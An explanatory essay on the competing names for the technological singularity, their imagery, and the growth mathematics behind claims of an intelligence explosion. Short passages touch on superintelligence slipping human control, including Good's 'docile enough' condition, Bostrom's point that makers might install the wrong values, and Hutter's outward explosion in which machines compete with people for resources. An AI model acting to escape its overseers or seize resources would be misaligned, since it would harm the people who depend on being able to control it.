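# Names for the technological singularity and the images they carry

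## What is being named, and what a name can assume

The technological singularity is a future period in which technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, would transform the world beyond present understanding. Scientists and writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on what to call it. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much larger audience. Other writers call it a "takeoff", a "Spike" or a "surge", and mockers call it the "Rapture of the nerds".

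The expectation is that people will someday build a machine, or alter a human brain, so that it does the work of scientists and engineers better than they do. That work includes designing the next machine, so research would speed up, and the economy, politics and daily life would then change faster or more deeply than the people living through it could follow.

A person can accept one part of this story and reject the next. Superhuman machines might arrive and change the world no faster than electricity did. Or ordinary research with better tools might bring very fast change without any superhuman mind. A name that covers the whole story makes it easy to miss that each part needs its own evidence.

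### Separate claims under one word

An early attempt to separate the parts of the singularity concept came out of an online debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson (1998) complained that conversations on the subject ranged too widely for anyone to examine anything closely. Hanson therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

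One of the commentators, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found at least three things that "the singularity" could mean. Verticality is a time when technology develops so fast that a graph of progress runs almost straight up. Superintelligence is the creation of an intellect far beyond the human one. Unpredictability is a time past which nobody can forecast anything, except perhaps what follows from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. If the first two came true and the third failed, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom called the choice between these descriptions "a purely verbal question", though one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other.

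Whether unpredictability is part of the definition of a singularity is a verbal question, because the machines, the pace of change and the quality of the forecasts would be the same either way. The choice still affects the argument, since anyone who expects a singularity defined as unpredictable has already conceded that forecasting stops there. Bostrom objected that people who really believed this would have no reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

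In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quotes Vinge's answer that verticality is "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Vinge reasoned by analogy: animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, humans adapt far faster because they can run simulations in their heads, and machines will run the simulations faster still. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up with the processors behind it, whether brains or chips, and cited two facts against it. Progress quickened greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century while brains ran at the same speed. Computers then became enormously faster, but progress hardly quickened. The second fact is weaker evidence because those computers were assisting human researchers, while Vinge was writing about machines that do the research themselves. Both facts concern whether faster minds lead to faster progress, not whether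 superintelligence is possible.

Hanson also thought Vinge's view was radical because of its short timescale. He supposed that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of improving technology might produce superhuman machines and a world that is hard to imagine. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that.

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) proposed a later division in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the overview chapter of an essay collection in which advocates and critics answered one another. Its full form has three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) explains that the chapter's own definition left out superintelligence because the editors took it to be implied. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computations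 per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad restates the scheme as a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a discontinuity that the growth brings about. His wording is useful because it requires an author to say what is growing.

Eden applies the term "discontinuity" to changes that take anywhere from a few hours to decades, though it is odd to call a change that takes decades a break. A sympathetic critic can also reject discontinuity and keep the other components. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier increases in complexity over cosmic history.

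The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the believers instead, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. On the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions with fair precision.
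- Event horizon. The core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. On the strong version, it is absolutely unpredictable, since to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one must play as well as Deep Blue.
- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is that minds able to improve minds close a feedback loop. On the strong version, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to superintelligence at the speed of electronics.

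The core claims support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099. That forecast contradicts both the strong event horizon claim that such predictions are impossible and the strong intelligence explosion claim that progress leaves the old curve once machines take over the research.

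Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity", though he finds that the main ones fall into much the same groups as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. One of the nine reverses the usual sense by making the singularity an inflexion point, when progress is at its fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky would not count this as a thesis, because it defines a moment without arguing that anything follows from it. Bostrom's own usage also varies. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he applies "the singularity hypothesis" only to the possibility that superintelligence emerges suddenly, perhaps within days of human-level AI.

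### Three curves that start out alike

Much of the disagreement over speed comes down to one exponent. Let x be the thing that grows, say the stock of technical knowledge, and write its rate of growth as

dx/dt = k·x^a

The constant k sets the overall pace of growth, and a sets how strongly growth depends on the current size of x. Sandberg uses the same equation, with different letters, to compare models of knowledge growth. Dividing by x gives the percentage rate of growth, k·x^(a−1), and the kind of growth depends on whether that rate changes as x gets bigger.

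If a = 1, the percentage rate is always k. This is exponential growth, x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting amount. The quantity doubles at regular intervals and becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

If a is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises with x, and the growth is hyperbolic. Dividing the equation by x^a and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

1/x^(a−1) = 1/x0^(a−1) − (a−1)·k·t

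The right-hand side falls steadily and hits zero at

t* = 1/((a−1)·k·x0^(a−1))

For the left-hand side to be zero as well, x must be infinite. So the formula reaches infinity at a definite date.

If k = 1 and x0 = 1, the solution is e^t when a = 1 and 1/(1−t) when a = 2. The second solution goes to infinity at t* = 1 because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so x doubles infinitely many times before t = 1.

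The third curve, called the S-curve or logistic curve, has a limit, K. Multiplying the exponential equation by the fraction of room remaining gives dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K). Growth is nearly exponential while x is small, is fastest when x reaches half of K, and then slows as x approaches K. One reason to expect knowledge to grow this way, according to Sandberg, is that there may be only so many useful facts about nature to find, and each discovery leaves fewer for the next researcher. In the table, K is 100.

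| Time | Exponential (a = 1) | Hyperbolic (a = 2) | S-curve (a = 1, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.42 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 5 | 148 | no value | 60 |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

At time 0.1 the three curves are within one per cent of each other, and no historical record of technology is accurate enough to tell them apart. The exponential and the S-curve are still within two per cent of each other at time 1, but by time 10 the exponential is more than two hundred times as high.

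Small changes in the exponent a also matter a lot. With k and x0 still at 1, x reaches infinity at time 10 if a is 1.1, and at time 100 if a is 1.01. Other cases fall between exponential growth and these power laws. Sandberg shows that if the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x, x outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date. If the rate rises with the square of the logarithm, x again reaches infinity in finite time.

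People have made this mistake with real data. Several researchers fitted world population to a hyperbola that runs to infinity at a fixed date, and the fit was good until about 1970, when population began to fall below the curve. Theodore Modis compiled a list of evolutionary turning points and found that a large S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same points and concluded that the rate of major change was doubling every decade.

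Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who took part in Hanson's 1998 debate, remarked that a simple resistive term removes any singularity, and that such terms always exist. Some economists go further and reject every model that contains an infinity, which in this equation rules out any exponent above 1. Sandberg thinks this is too strict. Theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take these as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A hyperbola can likewise describe growth well for a time, until growth follows a different pattern. That seems right, but it doesn't help date the change. Sandberg also thinks the word "singularity" leads some people to assume that the claim is about a literal infinity, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

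### Suddenness, direction and quality

Names for the singularity usually suggest more than a growth curve, and they can be compared by how sudden a change they imply, where it leads and what kind of change it is.

How sudden a change is depends on how long it lasts and how abruptly it begins, and partly on who is watching. Sandberg, following a sketch by Yudkowsky, describes a case with no acceleration, in which machine intelligence climbs at a constant rate from far below the human level. Observers are bad at telling one subhuman level from another, so for a long time they notice little. Then machine intelligence crosses the narrow range within which humans differ from one another, and the machines appear to have leapt from stupid to brilliant. A name that suggests a jump may therefore match what observers experience but misdescribe the process. Eden (2010) asked a conference in Munich whether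 a singularity resembles a phase transition, as when water freezes, or a long historical wave, and whether the word was appropriate at all.

The growth equation has no term for whether anybody benefits. Eden argues that "singularity" stands for two nearly opposite prospects. One is machine superintelligence, which writers often present as a threat to human existence. The other is the enhancement of human minds, which they usually present as a release from disease and ageing. He blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in public debate. Associating machines with danger and enhancement with benefit is only a habit, though, since machines could cure disease and enhanced people could be dangerous.

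Quality covers whether the change is violent or calm, whether outsiders can know anything about it in advance, and whether it is a difference of degree or of kind. These answers can change while the name stays the same. By the second day of the open discussion in September 1998, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", because Vinge had offered "qualitatively less understandable" instead. That is a much weaker claim, but "singularity" was still used for both.

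### How a picture brings claims with it

Most of these names are metaphors. A metaphor describes an unfamiliar thing as if it were a familiar one, and listeners use what they know about the familiar thing to fill gaps in what they know about the other. For example, "computer virus" correctly suggests something that copies itself and spreads from host to host. It can also lead listeners to assume, without anyone saying so, that the thing arises in nature, which is false because somebody wrote the program.

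A name for the singularity can suggest features through its image. "Intelligence explosion" suggests something fast and destructive, and "takeoff" suggests an aircraft with a pilot and a destination. The person who chose the name may have argued for one of these features and never considered the others. A feature is earned if an argument or some evidence supports it, and unearned if its only support is the image.

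Experiments can test whether such pictures change anyone's opinion. Psychologists speak of a framing effect when a description changes people's judgement while the facts stay the same. An example would be shoppers rating mince labelled "75 per cent lean" above the same mince labelled "25 per cent fat". Names for the singularity are harder to test, because two names seldom describe the same facts. A person who is more alarmed by "intelligence explosion" than by "accelerating change" may be responding to the image of a blast, or may have correctly understood that the first phrase is a stronger claim.

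## "Singularity": a word from mathematics and black holes

"Singularity", the oldest name for the technological singularity, is a technical term in mathematics and physics. Mathematicians call a point a singularity if a function stops behaving normally there. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. As the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* explains, physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole. In their models, mass there is squeezed into so small a space that gravity approaches infinity. Writers about the future took two pictures from this, one of a quantity that rises to infinity and one of a place that nobody outside can see into. The future could match one picture without matching the other.

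### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958, in a memorial article on his friend John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology. He wrote that it seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage.

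"Essential singularity" has a specific meaning in mathematics. An example is the function e^(1/x) at zero. Whereas 1/x² grows towards infinity as x approaches zero from either side, e^(1/x) goes to infinity from above and to zero from below. If x can be a complex number, e^(1/x) takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close x stays to zero. This meaning would suit a claim about unpredictability better than one about endless growth. But von Neumann may not have meant the phrase so exactly, since the only record is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation, and "essential" is also an ordinary adjective.

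Vinge seems to have found Ulam's article only in the early 1990s, when he looked for precursors. He told the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the term in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In 2012 he told Wired that a black hole had come to mind, probably while he was speaking, because so few kinds of information can get out of one. He thought the term was the only thing he said on the panel that made a special difference.

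Vernor Vinge put the word "singularity" into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, the earliest use that the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* records. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As an example, he said that novelists who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

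Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the problem by leaving the event out. Its characters have skipped millions of years in stasis and find that everyone else disappeared in the twenty-third century. Some think humanity passed into a superhuman state, while others suspect an alien attack or a war. The survivors have almost no evidence to settle the question, so the novel's "singularity" could have been good or bad.

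In the 1993 paper, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge used the image in a forecast. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so along with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who appeared to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

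Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) changed the meaning again, defining the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Because this singularity is a period rather than a point, it can already have begun, as some technology executives now claim. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, so that the intelligence after the singularity would still represent human civilization, a much more hopeful image than the centre of a black hole.

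Kurzweil nevertheless calculated a date, 2045. He put the power of one brain at 10^16 calculations per second, or about 10^26 for ten billion people. He estimated that by the mid-2040s the world would be adding about 10^35 calculations per second of computing capacity every year, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose, because exponential growth looks the same at every point. His figures imply that the computing power a dollar buys rises tenfold about every two and a half years. If he had required a margin of a million instead of a billion, the date would have been about 2037.

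### A quantity that reaches infinity

Exponential growth never becomes infinite, yet people on both sides of the argument treat the singularity as its natural end. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who rejects the whole idea, describes it in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) as exponential growth worked through to its logical conclusion. Vinge wrote in 1993 of "an exponential runaway". Kurzweil went further and argued that the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially, but even that curve is finite at every date.

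Infinity needs doublings that come ever faster, and Yudkowsky gave a well-known example in a 1996 essay. Suppose that computer speed doubles every two years, and then machines as capable as the human researchers take over the research. Their first doubling also takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the same amount of work takes them one year, then six months, then three. The total is

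2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After n doublings the machines run at 2^n times their original speed, and 4/2^n years remain. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times faster, with a day and a half left. After twenty, they are a million times faster, with two minutes left. The thirtieth doubling must take about an eighth of a second, less time than light needs to circle the Earth, and physical limits would end the series long before the speed became infinite.

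The sum also depends on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs r times as much research as the last, the total is 4/(2 − r) years, as long as r is less than 2. The machines reach infinity in 8 years if r is 1.5 and in 40 years if r is 1.9. If r is exactly 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did when humans did the research, and the machines never reach infinity.

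Hanson argued in the 1998 debate that the work does get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Engineers had better computers every year, but their design tasks had become harder too.

Some steps may not speed up with thought. Max More, a philosopher who also took part, observed that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Similarly, if a factory needs at least a month to build each generation of machines, however quickly the designers work, speed can double at most once a month. Growth is then exponential again and never reaches infinity, but speed could still rise about four thousandfold a year.

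Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had put the doubling argument into mathematical form in 1985. In his version, a community of machine researchers takes four years to double its speed, then two, then one, and so on, reaching what he called an "infinity point" after eight years.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had found an infinity in real data a generation earlier. In 1960, they fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

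N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the formula gives an infinite population. The decimal corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the date in the paper's title. The formula corresponds to an exponent a of about 2.01 in the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^a.

Von Foerster's team had reason to expect such a curve because people can cooperate. Animals compete for a fixed supply of food, so crowding slows their population growth. The team treated humanity instead as a single coalition in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays the game better, which allows it to grow even faster.

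The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For the first fifteen years, population was higher than the formula predicted, even though the formula ends in infinity. But the percentage growth rate had already peaked, at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and it is now below 1 per cent. Women had fewer children as countries grew richer and more children survived. Because population was above the formula's curve when growth began to slow, it did not drop below the curve until the 1990s. For about three decades, someone checking only the number of people would have thought the forecast was doing well.

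Later fits moved the date. In a 2001 paper, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to world population and economic indices and found a singularity at about 2052, give or take ten years. Vinge listed the paper among the references in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) and noted that they had come upon strangeness in the near future from a very different direction. His description is fair. A curve fitted to population contains nothing about superhuman machines, so agreement between its date and a predicted date for such machines would be weak evidence for either.

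Vinge's idea of the singularity did not depend on anything becoming infinite. When von Thorn (2002) asked him what mechanism could send progress up a vertical asymptote, a line that a curve approaches as it rises without limit, Vinge answered that such asymptotes are "really a statement of a simple model". The singularity is the point where some other model has to take over. In the 2005 talk he defended the mathematical analogy on the same ground, saying that a singularity is a place where a function loses some regularity and that nothing has to become infinite there.

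He was right about the mathematics. The graph of |x|, the size of x without its sign, has a sharp corner at zero, which mathematicians call a singularity even though the graph's height there is zero. Vinge's 1993 paper draws a comparison with another finite example, the shock wave that forms when a gas flows faster than sound. In the simplest equations, the pressure jumps at the shock from one finite value to another.

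But few readers will think of corners or shock waves. Peter McCluskey, another of the 1998 commentators, complained that the mathematical sense encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect an instant jump when they should expect an S-curve. Vinge agreed that this was probably the word's greatest weakness: "it implies that something is going infinite, which I certainly did not mean". The evidence of the doubling series and the population curve does not support that implication either.

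### A wall across the future

In the same replies, Vinge wrote that he did mean to convey, in part, a "wall" or "prediction horizon". In 1993 he had described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future. He argued that the future depends on who does the inventing, and that if those minds are as far above people as people are above other animals, people cannot foresee what they will invent.

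Vinge's view of how much we can know about events after the singularity varied over the years. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview from June 1995, he told Kevin Kelly that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable". In 1998 he called them only "less understandable". But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and added that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. Vinge (2010) said that people knew no more about the world after the singularity than they had in 1993.

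Still, Vinge speculated about what lay beyond the wall. His 1993 paper discusses human extinction, human-level minds that serve as parts of larger ones, and a world of benevolent gods. In 1998 he remarked that if the transition were slow, speculation about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death. This is sensible advice, but he could not have given it if he believed the wall was completely opaque.

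In the debate that Hanson organised, Bostrom warned that defining the singularity as unpredictable "really does tend to create a mental block". He suggested that some things might be predictable. For example, a superintelligence would probably start to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several such agents competed, economic reasoning should explain some of their behaviour.

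Bostrom suggested predicting what a superintelligence would do from its goals. If its makers succeed in giving it their values, and it has the power to remake the world, the world should end up arranged to suit those values. A forecaster could then predict the outcome without predicting the steps, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can foresee the result but not the champion's moves. This works only if the forecaster knows the values, and Bostrom allowed that the makers might install the wrong ones by mistake. He also noted that even if the values are known, it might be hard to compute which arrangement of matter serves them best, or to imagine living in it.

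Michael Nielsen, a physicist, objected that prediction is a matter of degree. Predicting something means giving some outcomes higher odds than others, as anyone could before the 1996 American presidential election. People can also rule some outcomes out. Relativity, for example, gives good grounds to think that no mind, however clever, will send a signal faster than light. Hanson thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", without a sharp barrier.

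Fog seems a better image than a wall for what forecasters face. They can judge the physical limits on a superintelligence fairly well, but they are unsure of its goals and can tell almost nothing about its culture, if it has one. Vinge's comparison with animals supports the image of a very thick fog but not a wall, because a goldfish cannot form any theory of human beings, while people already have a partly worked-out theory of minds in general. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer to this point, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

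The image of a wall also fits the event horizon of a black hole better than the singularity. The singularity is at the centre, and the event horizon is the surface around it. Nothing inside that surface can get out, not even light, so outsiders can't learn what happens within. When Vinge explained that little information gets out of a black hole, he was describing an effect of the event horizon, but he used the word "singularity" for it.

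A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, argues that Kurzweil's idea should be called an event horizon instead of a singularity. Something infinite happens at a singularity, whereas an event horizon is a surface beyond which one can never know anything. The two look alike from a fixed position outside, but to an observer falling in, the horizon always seems to be further down. Alexander Chislenko, who commented in the 1998 debate, had preferred "Concept Horizon" for a similar reason, because a horizon exists only relative to an observer and stays out of reach as the observer moves.

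Vinge answered the case for "horizon" in a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list in September 1998. He conceded that "horizon" better describes what a person who became greater than human would see, and that it implies continuing change. But he thought it sounded too much like past technological horizons, which people had crossed with their inborn flexibility. He also thought it suggested that the same person arrives on the other side. He argued that one can say a four-cell embryo has been enhanced into a child, but the change is so large that "horizon" hardly describes it.

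His objection works against an ordinary horizon, which recedes as a walker approaches, but it is weaker against an event horizon, which nobody can cross and come back from. "Event horizon" is therefore a more accurate name than "singularity", because it keeps the serious part of Vinge's idea without implying an infinity.

The event horizon comparison is still too strong, because a physical event horizon blocks all knowledge from the outside, while Vinge's critics would grant him at most a loss of detail. The image of a black hole also suggests danger. The blog post says that gravity tears apart anyone who comes near the horizon, and expresses hope that Kurzweil's version will be gentler. This is true of a small black hole, but a traveller could cross the horizon of a very large one unharmed. Neither kind of black hole is evidence about whether people would survive the technological singularity.

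### Templeton asks for a better word

In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (September 2004), Brad Templeton, who had published a hypertext edition of one of Vinge's novels, asked his blog's readers for a replacement. He thought the concept was important but the term was "wrong for those who understand the mathematical meaning and meaningless to those who don't". He gave language as an example of an earlier singularity. Ancestors without speech could never have understood poetry, however long anyone spent explaining it. Yet language developed continuously, with no undefined point, and nobody can identify the second at which it became capable of Shakespeare.

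Templeton wanted a word that suggested a blind corner, which travellers cannot see round until they reach it. He admitted that a corner did not convey the acceleration that caused the trouble. Readers suggested "the Spike" and "technological phase change", among others, and Templeton proposed another name in 2008.

The mathematical half of his complaint is weaker than it looks. Templeton himself listed sharp corners among the things that mathematicians call singularities, and he wrote that 1/x rises "exponentially" near zero, when it rises hyperbolically. That he made this slip while objecting to loose use of the word suggests that the word is easy to misread. In 2006 a commenter named Steve answered the other half, saying that people can learn what a term means and mostly need a label that they can pronounce and that isn't already taken. But mathematicians and physicists were already using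 "singularity".

In Templeton's comment thread, Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, objected that the complaint assumed a change slow enough for people to keep up with. If a machine improved itself rapidly, people might look back and identify "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". The word would then be very close to its mathematical meaning. Atkins also believed that Vinge had meant a specific moment, the creation of the first greater-than-human intelligence. A gentler word would therefore name a different event, a "slow Singularity" that might or might not happen.

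Atkins was right that the choice of word depends on a question of fact, since anyone who calls "singularity" too abrupt must have some view of how fast the change will be. But 75.8 hours is a finite time, and a change that takes that long can be as continuous as the growth of language. The first superhuman mind might arrive on a particular date without any break in the curve of progress.

Vinge also used the word for a slow transition. In his 2005 talk, a year after the exchange, he described a Singularity that would take years, and said people might disagree about when it began and ended. He thought this kind was safer than the fast one.

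## "Intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement"

"Singularity" describes how the future would look to people who can't follow it. "Intelligence explosion" also names a cause, which is that machines design better machines. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, introduced the phrase in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His argument takes only a few sentences:

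- An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- The design of machines is one of those activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
- The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

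The argument works well for one step. The first machine that is better at design than the people who built it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. But as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good left it implicit that the step can be repeated. Even endless repetition doesn't guarantee an explosion. If the first successor is better by one unit, the next by half a unit and the next by a quarter, the machines improve forever but never gain more than two units in total. Good also needed a claim about how large the gains are and how quickly they come.

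Good's condition that the machine be docile concerns whether people benefit from the explosion, not whether it happens. Ord and Thorstad both stop quoting Good just before he states the condition, which is reasonable in papers about growth. The phrase "intelligence explosion" also leaves it out. Good was imagining a machine that would explain to its makers how to control it, and the image of an explosion doesn't suggest such a machine.

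### Fuel, ignition and chain reaction

An explosion needs fuel, ignition, and a reaction that spreads very fast. In AI, the fuel is the improvement still possible in software and chips, and the ignition is the first machine that can take over the research. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, writes that people usually regard the first superintelligences as "the ignition of the detonation cord towards the singularity". He is not sure that there is a moment of ignition, because market forces may already have made the outcome unavoidable.

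A nuclear explosion adds the idea of critical mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface, so each split causes fewer than one further split on average and the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, the average is above one and the reaction grows. In Yudkowsky's strong version of the intelligence explosion, the process likewise grows if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement on average.

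However, power stations use the same chain reaction. Suppose operators let a reactor's power rise by a thousandth with each generation of splits, so that it doubles in about 700 generations. A small fraction of the neutrons come out seconds late, which stretches the average generation to about a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about a minute, slow enough to control. If all the neutrons came out at once, a generation would last roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, and the power would double before anyone could respond. The image of a bomb therefore fits only if the reaction is above the threshold and its generations are very short, and Good establishes neither.

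The image of an explosion implies that the change is extremely sudden and violent, and that it spreads outward with no destination and nobody steering. Hutter's paper shows that the direction could matter a great deal. In what he calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. People outside would soon lose track of what was going on in them, but could watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter, and people have to compete with them for resources or flee. Only the outward kind is violent in the way the image suggests. At present, the world is building both more computers and faster ones.

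"Explosion" also has a milder sense. "Population explosion", a common phrase when Good was writing, referred to growth over decades. The Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main groups of animals appeared, took millions of years. Good may have meant the word only in this milder sense, but later writers readily thought of a bomb, as "ignition" and "detonation cord" show.

### When gains outrun difficulty

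In the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^a, growth is explosive if a is greater than 1. Ord shows how recent models of AI research arrive at a value for a. They start from a model of ideas by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because two researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is greater than 0, because ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

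Now suppose that software does the research, and let A be the efficiency of that software. The amount of labour is then the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, a is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β. That requires each gain in ability to make the next gain easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, a is 1.2 and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If β is 0.9, a is 0.8 and A eventually grows in line with the fifth power of time, which is fast but slower than any exponential.

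In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty of research will outweigh the gains from self-improvement. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easy to catch go first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteen-fold, and chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by using more labour and capital. Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder whoever works on them. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

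The reply to falling research productivity is that AI progress can also increase the number of researchers. The chip industry had to hire more engineers as chips improved, but more efficient AI software lets the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, models several fields of research that make one another more productive. It finds that automation can offset diminishing returns, both through this feedback between fields and because higher output pays for more research.

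*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of the returns to research effort, r, whose threshold is also 1. It cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

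Chan's team, which includes Davidson, acknowledges that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. The estimates still weaken Thorstad's appeal to chips and drugs, because they come from the field in question and already account for diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence against his other point, that an intelligence explosion needs fast growth to continue through several orders of magnitude. He accepts that research might go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The estimates of r come from past progress, and nobody knows whether r would stay above 1 for long enough.

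### How long each round takes

Ord adds another condition. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, with each system helping to build the next. He calls the length of a round the "generation time", a term from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose that each round takes a fixed time and adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite after any number of rounds. If ability instead grows continuously by the same rule, it reaches infinity in the time one round takes. So the infinity comes from the assumption that each gain immediately helps produce the next.

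If the generation time can shrink, ability can again become infinite at a finite date. Ord proves that this happens if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters. If round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability A by 2^A, ability grows extremely fast but stays finite at every finite date, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to ability, ability does become infinite at a finite date.

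That result doesn't make the second process an explosion in any ordinary sense. It reaches infinity at about time 100.6, but by time 13.5 the machines have completed a million rounds and gained only about 14 units of ability.

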